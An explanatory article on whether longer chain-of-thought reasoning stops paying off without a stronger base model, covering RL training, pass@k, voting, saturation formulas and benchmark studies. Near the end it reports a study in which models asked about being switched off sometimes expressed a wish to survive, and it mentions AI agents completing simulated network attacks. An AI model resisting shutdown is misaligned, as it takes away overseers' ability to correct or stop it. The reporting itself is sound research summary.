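# Does longer chain-of-thought reasoning stop paying off when the base model stays the same?

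## What are a base model, a reasoning model and test-time compute?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, called its chain of thought or "thinking", before it gives an answer. OpenAI popularised reasoning models in 2024 with o1, whose launch charts showed accuracy rising with more training and with more thinking. By 2026, reasoning models had become a standard part of new releases (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*).

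A longer chain of thought uses more computation but doesn't change the network that generates it. Developers can therefore improve results by having the existing network do more reasoning or by building a stronger one. The question is whether the first approach gives diminishing returns without a stronger base model, which is the network as it stands after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

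### From raw text to a finished model

Olmo 3 Think is a good model to follow through its training because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. The larger of its two sizes has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, largely text from the web. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. Two much shorter stages of the same kind followed, one on material rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. The result is the base model. It can continue almost any text and can solve some problems that way, but it has not been trained to work on a problem until it reaches a correct answer.

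Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo in three stages. They first trained it to imitate written-out solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses (preference tuning), and finally used reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The program checks only the answer, not the reasoning that led to it.

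The Chinese company DeepSeek made this method widely known. For each question, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had the model write 16 attempts. They then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So practice on a problem can help only if the base model already solves it occasionally, which is one reason to suspect that the base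 model limits what RL can do.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without an imitation stage first, and named the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although the training did not reward length. Both length and score jumped late in training, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

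The developer does all this training once. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that Olmo's pretraining took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the processors used to train models), while preference tuning and RL for the reasoning version took about 97,000. Generating Olmo's practice attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, used 87% of the energy in those two stages. The ratio was even larger for DeepSeek, which used 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and 101,000 for the RL that made R1-Zero. These figures leave out failed runs and experiments, which made up 82% of all computing in the Olmo project.

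### What the user chooses

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but it uses computation each time it turns a question into a chain of thought and an answer. This computation is called test-time compute, or inference compute. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the thinking takes anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per request. Users of OpenAI's API cannot see those tokens but pay for them as output, so 10,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token answer cost the same as 10,500 tokens of visible text.

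Users of commercial models can influence the amount of reasoning through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", although each model accepts only some of them. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide, its Claude models skip thinking on simple tasks at "low", and always think at "max", with no constraint on depth. At any level, a model still writes more for a hard question than for an easy one, so the responses to two requests at "high" may differ greatly in length and price.

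Four quantities can grow along this path, and the word "scaling" may refer to any of them.

| Quantity | What more of it means | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | A larger network, or more text to learn from | The developer, once |
| RL compute | More practice problems, attempts or training steps | The developer, once |
| Tokens per attempt | A longer chain of thought | The user, at every request |
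| Number of attempts | Several separate tries at the same problem, then a vote or a check | The user, at every request |

Lengthening one attempt is called serial scaling because each token has to wait for the one before it. Running separate attempts side by side is called parallel scaling. In *RL for LLMs*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a Stanford class that parallel attempts return an answer sooner but use computation less efficiently. Still, taking the most common answer from a group of attempts raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Brown also described how far serial scaling has gone, from seconds of work for o1 to minutes for its successor o3, and now days or weeks for systems that chain many model calls together.

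### Units and scores

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a standard approximation that *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) uses to budget its experiments. DeepSeek built its finished model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base as R1-Zero through a longer training process. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 37 billion × 10,000, or 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

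Training used as much computation as roughly four billion such chains, a gap of between nine and ten orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. This gap explains much of the appeal of test-time compute. A user with one important problem can pay for a hundred times more thinking on it, whereas a hundred times more pretraining is a company-wide budget decision. The comparison changes for a developer who wants to give everyone the extra thinking, because the developer must pay for it across millions of users.

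Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. A model's output varies between attempts, so testers average over several. Guo and colleagues ran each AIME question 64 times, so a question the model got right 16 times would count as 25%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

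Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. If one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@k is therefore a rough guide to which problems a model can solve at all, but it overstates how often a user gets a correct answer unless something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt.

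### Holding the base model fixed

"Does longer thinking stop paying off?" can mean any of three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

- Does one finished model gain less from each further token? Leave every parameter alone, set the same problems at several thinking lengths, and compare the scores.
- Does more RL on one base run out? Start from a single saved copy of the base model, continue the RL for longer and longer with the same kind of problems and the same tools, and test each resulting version at the same set of thinking lengths.
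- Does a stronger base raise the limit? Repeat the whole exercise from a base model with more pretraining behind it, and change nothing in the RL.

The answers can differ. One model might gain nothing from reasoning beyond 30,000 tokens, while a version trained with more RL on the same base kept improving well past that point. In that case, the plateau would reflect a limit of the finished model rather than of the base.

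The experiment on a finished model is the easiest because the base doesn't change without further training. The tester still has to control the length of the thinking. Models write more when a question is hard, so sorting answers by length would make long thinking look harmful. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how a group from Stanford and the University of Washington controlled the length with a small model called s1. They cut thinking short by inserting the marker that ends it, and prolonged it by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait". The model then carried on, and its accuracy rose with the length. Outsiders can do this with a model they run themselves, but commercial services allow less control. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic rejects any request that sets a budget of thinking tokens, so a tester has to choose an effort level and count the tokens afterwards.

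Experiments on RL need the base model itself, but laboratories seldom release it or even name it. When the research organisation Epoch AI tried in 2025 to measure what reasoning training had added, it had to guess which models to compare. It treated GPT-4o as the "likely predecessor" of o1, and said o3 might be based on GPT-4.1 instead. For Anthropic, it could compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, which is one model in two modes. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet was less reliable, because only Anthropic knew what else had changed. Laboratories also tend to change several parts of training at once. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model's improvement to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

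Open releases make it easier to compare a reasoning model with its base, but not every open model comes with one. Qwen 3 32B, which Olmo's developers treat as their closest rival, has no published base model. DeepSeek did publish one, V3-Base, and comparing it with R1-Zero is much cleaner than the more obvious comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, because, as Epoch AI points out, V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1.

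A base model may also have already trained on examples of reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base saw a significant volume of reasoning traces in its pretraining data, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added thinking traces to Olmo's later pretraining to prepare it for the next stages of training. A "stronger" base may therefore be one that has had more practice at reasoning, which makes bases hard to compare. Olmo 3 comes closest to removing this problem. Its developers ran RL directly on a base whose training data anyone can inspect, after removing practice problems that overlapped with that data. They used the version with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and how far the results apply to commercial systems is a matter of judgement.

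## What counts as diminishing returns, and what shape should the curve have?

Two people can accept every number from an experiment on a fixed model and still disagree about whether its returns are diminishing. The phrase has three common meanings:

- Each extra token adds less to the score than the one before.
- Each tenfold increase in tokens adds less than the previous tenfold increase.
- Extra tokens add nothing, so the score has reached a plateau.

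The first claim is weak because it can be true at every length while the model's score keeps rising as it thinks for longer. Only the third claim, if true, would mean that longer thinking is pointless.

### Straight lines on logarithmic charts

Over part of their range, scores often follow a log-linear curve:

S = a + b · log₁₀(T)

Here S is the score in percentage points, T is the number of tokens, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1,000 tokens and 80% with 100,000. The score rises 60 points over two tenfold increases, so b is 30 and the score at 10,000 tokens is 50%. The first 30 points take 9,000 extra tokens and the second 30 take 90,000. The slope of the curve, b/(T · ln 10), falls from 13 points per thousand tokens at the start to 0.13 at the end. Returns therefore diminish per added token, although each tenfold increase still adds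 30 points.

No test score can follow this formula at every token count. In the example, the formula predicts a score below 0% for fewer than about 215 tokens and above 100% for more than about 464,000, so the real curve must flatten at both ends into an S. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the accuracy of open models as rising steadily on a logarithmic scale until it reaches a "knee", which comes sooner on easy tests than on hard ones.

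Researchers have to decide how flat the curve must be to count as diminishing returns. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) take the points gained in the last doubling of the token budget and convert them to a gain per tenfold increase. They report diminishing returns if the result is under 1 point, which is equivalent to a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling. The model in the example doesn't have diminishing returns by this definition, even though a token at the end adds a hundredth of what a token added at the start.

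Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) discusses the charts with logarithmic horizontal axes that OpenAI used to present o1 and o3. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, but the compute needed for each further point rises exponentially. People are more used to logarithmic vertical axes, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line understates exponential progress. Ord later found a straight line on a log-x chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

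These charts also make large differences in spending look small. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the o3 results took between ten and a thousand times as much computation as the cheapest o1 result, and Ord points out that OpenAI never showed the two at the same cost. The vertical gap between them therefore reflects both a better model and more computation. In April 2025 Ord noticed that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 run had risen from $20 to $200 per task in a revised chart, a change that moves a point by one gridline on a logarithmic axis.

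With logarithmic returns, scores can still rise at constant spending, because each time the cost of computation falls by a given factor, the score rises by a fixed number of points. Ord estimated in early 2025 that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed by a factor of three a year and that computation was getting 1.4 times cheaper, for a combined factor of about four. With b at 30, a factor of four adds 18 points a year. But most of that gain comes from changing the model. For a finished model, the only dependable gain comes from cheaper hardware, which adds about 4 points a year.

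### Repeated sampling

An exponential rise in cost is, to Ord, the "characteristic signature of brute force". The simplest brute-force method is to run the model again and again and keep any correct answer, so its score is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a single problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds rises quickly with k. If each attempt has a probability p of 10% of succeeding, about seven more attempts halve the remaining chance of failure, and 44 attempts bring it below 1%. The average success rate over a benchmark rises more slowly, usually as a power law, in which failures fall in proportion to k raised to some negative power. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*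 They confirmed on 128 MATH problems that failures on each problem fall exponentially, and traced the slower average to the spread of p between problems.

For example, a made-up benchmark could have four equal groups of problems, with the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt falling tenfold from one group to the next.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
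| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average | 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% | 100% |

Each group of problems goes from mostly unsolved to solved within a roughly hundredfold increase. Because the mix contains groups that improve one after another, the average follows a straight line, gaining 22 to 25 points for each tenfold increase until it nears the top.

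Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version, that failures after k attempts fall as k⁻ᵇ (this b is an exponent, unrelated to the slope above) if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A small b means that many problems are nearly impossible for the model. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b is 1 and sixteen times as many when b is 0.25.

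This is why Ord could not tell from OpenAI's chart whether o1's method was any cleverer than repeated sampling. Both methods give nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 did better, but the shape of the line did not support that guess.

If p is exactly zero for a tenth of the problems, the average cannot exceed 90% unless the model changes.

### Voting

When no checker can pick out the correct attempt, researchers usually take the most common answer instead, which is called majority voting or self-consistency.

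Suppose that 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, 40% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered over many others. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its underlying probability, so the shared wrong answer becomes more likely to win. The right answer wins 30% of the time with one vote, about 11% of the time with 100, and less than once in 10,000 with 1,000. If all the errors had been scattered, the right answer would win almost every time with many votes.

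As the number of attempts grows, the vote on each problem becomes almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong, and the benchmark score approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick prove this and measure how far voting falls short of picking a correct answer whenever one appears. They used 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the voting score levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The correct answer won more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems. The other 25 points came from problems where it won with a minority of the votes because the wrong answers were split.

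In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. This lowered accuracy only modestly, since reasoning also cut the number of problems on which a vote could change the outcome by a factor of 2.7.

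*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two signals that take little compute for predicting which problems to put to a vote: how much a few samples agree, and how uncertain the model is about its next token. Neither worked on small models and hard science questions. Voting therefore does plateau, but the plateau is in choosing answers, and a good checker would remove it without any change to the model.

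### A formula for saturation

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, put a plateau directly into the formula:

F(N) = F_max · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

N is the number of separate answers, or the number of rounds in which the model reconsiders its previous answer. F_max is the best score the model could ever reach. The next unit after N adds F_max · p · (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks by the same proportion each time. To find where to stop, choose the smallest gain worth paying for, ε, and solve for N:

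N* = ln(ε / (F_max · p)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With F_max at 80%, p at 20% and a minimum gain of one point, N* is 13. By then the score is 75.6%.

This is useful for budgeting, but it can't show whether a plateau exists, because F_max assumes one. It also assumes that attempts are independent and that there is no outside checker. For rounds of rethinking, it assumes that the model keeps the right answer once it has found it.

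The experiments in the same paper contradict that last assumption. A model with 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly reconsidered its answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It had answered 43% of them correctly at least once after four rounds, and 70% after 32 rounds. But its final answers were right only 30% of the time, the same as without any rethinking.

Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.74 and 0.80 between the predicted and observed stopping points for separate answers. But they estimated p for each problem from up to 32 attempts at that same problem, so these correlations are closer to a check of fit than a test of forecasts. For rethinking, the printed estimate of p is k/32 for a problem first solved in round k, which makes problems solved later look easier than those solved earlier. The standard estimate would be 1/k.

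*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows each round of reasoning to turn a right answer wrong, with probability a, or a wrong answer right, with probability b. The chance of being right then converges to b/(a + b). If a is 10% and b is 20%, the limit is 67%, whatever the starting point. A model that starts at 50% on a question improves, and one that starts at 80% gets worse. This version still assumes that only the correctness of the latest answer matters for the next round, but it allows for improvement, no change and decline, all of which testers see.

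Both models count whole answers or whole rounds. Neither describes what happens inside a single chain of thought as it gets longer.

### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose each tenfold increase in tokens halves a model's error rate, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. Returns per tenfold increase diminish when measured in percentage points (10, 5, then 2.5) but stay constant when measured by the proportion of errors removed. A score that cannot exceed 100% must flatten as it approaches the top, so that flattening isn't evidence that the model has stopped improving. Which measure is more useful depends on the task. Where one mistake can ruin hours of work, going from 90% to 95% may be worth much more than going from 20% to 25%.

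The curve's steepness also depends on whether the horizontal axis measures tokens or computation. In standard language models, each token draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Where attention accounts for most of the computation, a tenfold increase in tokens requires a hundredfold increase in computation, so a gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens is only 15 points per tenfold increase in computation.

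The curve's shape also depends on which answer is counted. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and give credit once any submission is correct, so the curve can level off but never fall. When they counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most of their benchmarks, with the largest drop on a medical test where models found good answers and then abandoned them.

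Even a well-chosen score may be a poor guide to value. The LessWrong post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit everyday use, but suggests that they matter less if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. On that view, one such success could justify the total cost even as the curve flattens.

### Reasoning that builds on its own results

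Ord's warning does not settle whether returns have to be logarithmic. For some kinds of search, they are worse than logarithmic. Suppose the quality of a model's proposals follows a bell curve and a perfect judge picks the best. The best of 10 proposals lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 only 3.2. Returns are a little better for looking further ahead in a game or a plan, where each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities, and so the compute needed, by a constant factor. Pruning can improve them, as in Ord's example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. This halves the exponent in the growth of compute and so doubles the slope on a logarithmic chart.

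Unlike separate attempts, later steps in a long chain of thought can build on what earlier steps have established. If every step adds the same amount of progress, total progress is proportional to the number of steps. If the tenth step adds a tenth as much as the first and the hundredth adds a hundredth as much, total progress grows logarithmically. Which pattern holds depends on whether intermediate results make the next step easier and whether the model can tell a sound result from a bad one.

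*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one family of problems, the returns to longer reasoning can increase rather than diminish. The model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points and must say which of two destinations connects to a starting point. Suppose the links form two separate paths, each 100 links long, and one step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point. A simple procedure always finds the answer with 99 lookups, but no procedure does better than a coin toss with 49 or fewer. The first 49 lookups therefore add nothing to the score, and the later ones raise it from 50% to 100%.

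Many short chains cannot replace a long one on this puzzle. Assuming a conjecture from complexity theory, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that voting among chains of fixed length does no better than guessing as the graph grows, unless the number of chains grows faster than any polynomial, while a single chain of polynomial length is enough. In their tests on a branching version of the puzzle, three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance.

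*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar advantage on long tasks in which a model must carry out many steps in order. A chain of thought improved the results of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a lot, while majority voting over answers given without thinking barely improved them, even with as many tokens. *Scaling over Scaling*, by contrast, found that separate attempts beat rethinking on mathematics, but there the model was reconsidering a finished answer, which gives it much less to build on than an unfinished calculation.

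The graph result is narrow, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that once a chain is long enough for the problem, lengthening it further brings diminishing returns and extra attempts become a better use of compute. Each problem then has something like a threshold length. If the thresholds in a benchmark are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, each tenfold increase in length solves another half of the problems, and the average is log-linear again. A straight line on Ord's charts is therefore compatible with every problem switching suddenly from unsolved to solved, provided the model can use chains as long as the problems require.

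## Where do current models stop gaining from more thinking, and when do they get worse?

Models' scores level off at very different points on different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that six frontier models had all levelled off on medical questions by 16,000 tokens, while ten models were all still improving on hacking exercises at 50 million tokens. They did not retrain any model, so each base model stayed the same as the number of tokens increased.

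### Seven benchmarks and up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment used five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (specialist questions from many fields), and HealthBench (medical advice, judged against doctors' criteria). It tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released from May 2025 to March 2026.

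McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests. Ten models had attempted 71 short exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The token budget for each run was 5 to 30 million in the main experiment, 50 million in the exercises and up to 100 million in The Last Ones.

These budgets count everything a model reads and writes, not just the length of one chain of thought. An agent (a model that works in steps, often with tools) rereads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens. The main experiment capped thinking at 16,000 tokens per step, so the study mostly measures the value of working for longer.

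Two techniques, context compaction and resubmission, kept the runs going. In compaction, the model replaced older parts of its history with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Resubmission let the model submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it received a prompt to refine the answer or try something different. In one condition it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, and a run stopped early if the model gave three equivalent answers in a row.

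McFadyen and colleagues report how much the average score rose when they raised the token budget from the largest that testers usually allow to their own limit. For the two software benchmarks, where testers usually limit time or steps, they estimated the usual budget in tokens. Some of these increases are hundreds of times larger than others, so the raw gains are hard to compare. Dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew gives the points gained per tenfold increase in budget.

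| Benchmark | Usual budget and new limit (tokens) | Extension | Gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 10× | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| HLE | 64,000 to 5 million | 78× | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 625× | 0.3 | 0.1 |

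Terminal-Bench scores rose 1.3 points with 37% more tokens, while HealthBench scores rose 0.3 points with a 625-fold increase in tokens. Although both gains look negligible, Terminal-Bench scores were still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath scores. The estimate of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in tokens is rough because it extrapolates from the 37% increase, but gains were also large over a wider range of budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

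### How flat is a plateau?

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score grew by less than 1 point per tenfold increase. By this rule, no model had levelled off on Terminal-Bench or the hacking exercises, and every model had on HealthBench. On HLE, five of the six levelled off when they got no feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models had levelled off and others had not, with no clear pattern. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Apparently, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so because it was too weak to get further, and Claude Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack.

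Under this rule, one or two runs can change whether a curve counts as flat. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each model made 60 runs per condition. One run that succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to g_cap, so a FrontierMath curve counts as flat only if no run succeeded in that half. On HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, two late successes in 500 runs are enough to count as continued growth.

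A curve may also be flat because the model stopped before using its full budget. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath runs and all HealthBench runs ended with tokens left over because the model kept giving the same answer. HealthBench's flat curve therefore doesn't show that 10 million tokens of medical reasoning are useless, because the models never used that many. On Terminal-Bench, where the curves kept rising, about a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget.

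The study has other limits. It used one simple agent design, and a better one might have kept the scores rising. The FrontierMath problems are public, so newer models may have trained on them. The study also gave credit for any correct submission, which is more suitable for a programmer who can test every version of the code than for a patient who can't tell which of ten diagnoses is right.

Longer tasks explain some of the continued growth. About 8% of the hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. It found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.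 Larger budgets therefore let models complete longer tasks, and tests with a low limit miss successes on the longest ones. The length of hacking task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million.

### Newer models level off later

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than the others, most of which kept improving as budgets grew. The early plateau therefore came from those two models, not from the problems. It is unclear whether the newer models that kept improving did so because of a stronger base or more RL, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't say which of these models share a base.

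McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. For those tasks, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes before it succeeds. Their regressions imply the following changes from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

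| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

An older model could make up for lower efficiency by using more tokens, but not for shorter reach. Newer models solve tasks that older models failed even with millions of tokens to spare. On FrontierMath, nearly all the measured progress came from this greater reach or from better reliability. Some losses are hidden in the averages, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

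Newer models also make better use of one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The ten short runs did much better on HLE (61% against 42%) but only slightly better on FrontierMath (65% against 63%). GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved more FrontierMath problems with the single long run.

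### Losing a correct answer

A test that gives credit for any correct submission can't show a decline, so finding one requires a different design. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of two open models with 32 billion parameters, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, every 500 tokens of thinking up to 16,000. They controlled the length with the same "Wait" method as the original s1 experiment. This method may push a model past the lengths it was trained on.

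On 60 AIME problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, s1 fell from 47.6% to 45.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the DeepSeek model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and ended at 53.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which a correct AIME answer had turned into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed the answer to 198, reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice. In another 16, the model tried a different approach and made a mistake there, and in the last 10 its output degraded.

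These cases are better evidence than the falling averages. The DeepSeek model's score on AIME drops by 0.9 points, less than the 1.7 points a single problem is worth. The published counts of changed answers also don't fit their definition. Each count should include every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting budget rises. But the number of correct answers that become wrong grows from 31 to 83.

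Adding "Wait" may cause some of the reversals, since it leads the model to reconsider an answer it was about to give. Zhou and colleagues looked for this effect in 312 responses that had passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting. Accuracy also fell as these responses got longer, but models write more on harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

### Tasks that make thinking backfire

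Larger declines appear on tasks that researchers designed to produce them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer thinking did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so they built their own tasks and tested nine 2025 models on them. They asked for different amounts of thinking in one set-up, and in the other they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Ranking answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but a chain of thought may be long because it has already gone wrong, so asking for more thinking is the better test of whether length causes the errors.

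"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" describes five kinds of failure. One is distraction by irrelevant information, which affected Claude models. A typical question says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered "2" with no thinking, but with long thinking its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. DeepSeek-R1 did worse when its answers were ranked by length. With five distractions, its shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%.

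OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better but often mistook an easy question for a famous hard one. One question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and asks how many rooms there are. OpenAI's o3 did better when the question had more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

In the third case, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had by far the strongest link with grades, but as Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of students with their actual grades largely fixed this. The fourth case used logic puzzles in which clues determine who has which job, house and so on. The longest answers to a puzzle were less accurate than the shortest, and Gema and colleagues found that in the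 longest answers, models often tried every possibility and second-guessed sound deductions. When the researchers asked for more thinking, the results were less consistent. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, while DeepSeek-R1's declined.

The last case concerned attitudes rather than accuracy. When asked in various ways whether it minded being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed no wish to survive in 60% of its answers with little thinking and 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly with more thinking, from 72% to 76%.

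These results show that longer thinking can make a trained model worse, sometimes much worse. They are little help in estimating how often that happens in ordinary use, because Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where it does. Even on those tasks, some models improved. For example, o3 became more accurate as it thought for longer on the counting questions with distracting code.

### Higher effort settings

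*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, each at several effort settings. More effort usually helped on average. On the 2026 AIME, for example, seven of the eight models achieved or tied their best score at the highest setting.

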